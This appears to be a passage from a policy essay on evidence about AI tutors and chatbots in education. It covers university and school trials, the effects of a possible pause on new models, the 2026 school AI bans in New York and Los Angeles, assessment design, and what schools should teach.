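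The broadest university trial of 2026 let instructors design the AI. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in statistics, data analysis and related subjects. They randomly assigned classes to use AI immediately or wait a term. Some instructors made coaches that answered questions with more questions, and others made simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and by 0.32 when each student did.

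This is good evidence that AI can help when a teacher fits it to a course, but the gain could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval for the class figure runs from 0.02 to 0.51. Li and colleagues also could not tell which of the many designs worked. Students in the classes that waited could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home, so part of the gain may come from replacing bad uses of AI with better ones.

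Oreopoulos and Low found more modest results when they tested Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Khanmigo is a tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy and relies on OpenAI's technology, according to LA School Report. The students were behind in maths and used it alongside Khan Academy's exercises. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about the same gain as students get from the exercises without AI.

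One likely reason is that students rarely asked Khanmigo for help. Nearly all tried it, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. At about $15 per student per year, the program was still good value. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive programs often cost several thousand dollars per student.

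### What a pause would change

A pause on new general-purpose models would probably affect schools less than it would affect mathematics or programming, at least at first. Some efforts to get more from AI tutors change the software or the exercises and don't need a better model. Khan Academy responded to low use of Khanmigo by redesigning its software so that the tutor starts automatically during practice. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most encouraging signs of lasting gains from an AI tutor when students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

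Good organisation can matter even more. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) evaluates a program in India that set aside time for students to practise on Khan Academy under supervision. Practice rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks.

The evidence on whether better models help students learn more is weaker. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many earlier studies, found no significant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But there may be too few good studies to detect a real difference, and *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports an audit that found serious flaws in this field's combined studies.

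Schools would lose more from a long pause, because a tutor can improve only as far as its underlying model allows. Oreopoulos and Low leave open whether voice, vision or memory of the student would increase engagement.

If S. 5493 removed the leading models, schools would lose many products, but measured learning might not fall much. Khan Academy's exercises work without a chatbot, and automatic feedback on essays existed before ChatGPT. Walker and colleagues include a 2021 trial with about 19,000 Brazilian students, whose essay scores rose when they got such feedback. Adding human graders did not raise scores further. A program that only marks essays would have a good chance of staying lawful because it is so narrow.

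### Bans, exams and teachers

School authorities can restrict AI without a law on superintelligence. On 2 September 2026 the NYC Mayor's Office (2026) announced a one-year ban on generative AI for nearly 600,000 students, from the youngest through eighth grade (usually age 13 or 14). High schools will get AI lessons twice a year and a few supervised trials. New York City Public Schools' *AI and Screen Time Policy Updates* exempts assistive technology that students with disabilities need under their individual plans.

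Later the same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year ban for all its roughly 378,000 students. Mills Rodrigo (2026) notes in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that both districts had already blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 but softened their position within months. This time, organised groups of parents and teachers would oppose relaxing the moratoriums.

School AI bans are hard to enforce. Eight days before term began, Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that nobody had yet specified which tools New York's ban covered. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) says it may be impossible to turn off generative AI across a whole district. The Los Angeles ban applies only to the district's own devices, so students can still use AI on a phone at home.

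The bans therefore don't address the main danger in the Chinese study, which was unsupervised homework, but they stop some supervised uses that might help. The case for the bans is stronger for young children, because there is very little evidence that AI helps them learn. A one-year limit also gives officials time to write more precise rules.

Changing assessment addresses homework more directly. If marks depend on supervised exams, students gain less from handing in a chatbot's work. The University of Sydney divides assessments into secure ones, where staff supervise students and control the use of AI, and open ones, where students may generally use it. The division is sensible, but a three-hour exam can't test whether a student can carry out a research project over several weeks. A teacher can partly make up for this by questioning students about work they did at home.

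But exams alone don't make students do their own homework. Chinese students face closed-book entrance exams that help decide their futures, yet most of the AI users that Strömberg and colleagues studied appeared to have AI do their homework. Teachers could use short, frequent tests in class to detect this well before the final exam.

Teachers face a similar risk when they delegate their own work. Walker and colleagues include an English trial in which 259 science teachers prepared lessons with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it saved 25 minutes a week, or 31% of their preparation time, with no detectable loss of quality. But when researchers gave Turkish teachers a GPT-4o chatbot for a term, the teachers' students became less motivated, and scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. The teachers had mostly used the chatbot's materials with few changes.

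AI that advises a human tutor during a lesson has done better. In a trial with 900 American tutors, students mastered more topics when their tutors got suggestions from AI, and students of the least experienced tutors gained the most. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring* calls results of this kind the strongest so far. Grading is more sensitive, because a grade can affect a student's future. In March 2026, New York City published draft rules, later withdrawn, that encouraged teachers to plan lessons with AI but prohibited its use in grading, according to GovTech's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*.

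Official guidance varies. ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026) reports that at least 37 American states have guidance on AI in schools but no common definition of AI literacy. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, recommended a minimum age of 13 for using AI tools in class in its 2023 guidance. Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, describes newer advice based on a child's age and the skills the child is developing. Such advice fits the evidence better than a single rule for all uses, since the same chatbot can explain algebra to a student or do the student's homework.

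### What should schools teach?

The best curriculum depends on what AI will be able to do when today's pupils start work, which can only be forecast. A child who started school in September 2026 will probably finish in about 2039. If the MIRI treaty were in force throughout, that child would work with models much like today's, running on better software. If governments prohibited only superintelligence, as proposed in the 2025 statement, the child might have to compete with an AGI.

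People who want schools to teach AI skills argue that most jobs will involve using AI. President Trump took this position in an executive order on AI education in April 2025, and New York's new high school lessons reflect a more cautious version of it. Walker and colleagues report some evidence that such skills help. In a trial with 179 American undergraduates, the students who were better at writing prompts and checking the results learned more from ChatGPT. But the researchers didn't randomly assign that skill, so these students may simply have been better at studying. Particular techniques also go out of date quickly. Knowing how to check an answer will probably remain useful for longer, but it requires knowledge of the subject.

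This is one argument for general knowledge. The American educator E. D. Hirsch has argued since the 1980s that people need a broad stock of facts to understand what they read. In a 1988 experiment by Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie, weak readers who knew a lot about baseball understood a passage about a game better than strong readers who knew little. Similarly, the Turkish students who copied wrong answers didn't know enough maths to notice the mistakes. Employers may still pay people to check AI in 2039, but this becomes less likely as models make fewer mistakes. Either way, general knowledge would help people vote, look after their health and enjoy books.

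Others recommend practical trades. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2025 statement, suggested in an interview that year that young people train as plumbers, because AI will take longer to match people at physical work. This is plausible for the next decade, but a plumber who qualifies at 20 may work until 2070, and nobody knows how good robots will be by then. Eric Hanushek and colleagues compared workers in 11 countries and found that vocational education made it easier to get a first job, but people with a general education were more likely to be employed later in life. They suggested that general education helps people adapt to new technology. Their data come from the 1990s, however, and AI may threaten office work more than earlier technologies did.

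None of these choices fully solves the problem of how beginners gain experience. They have usually learned a profession by doing its simpler tasks, many of which AI can now do. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools did substantially worse on a later test without it. In another, using a drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later work without it, but not junior lawyers'. If these results hold more widely, giving beginners AI at work may not replace the practice they lose.

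Universities could provide more of that practice through placements and realistic projects, such as those with simulated clients in the 19-university trial. Employers could have trainees write a first draft before they consult AI. That would take longer, and a firm has little reason to pay for the extra time if the trainee may soon leave for a competitor. Governments already subsidise apprenticeships partly for this reason, and they could extend the subsidies to office work whether or not they restrict superintelligence.
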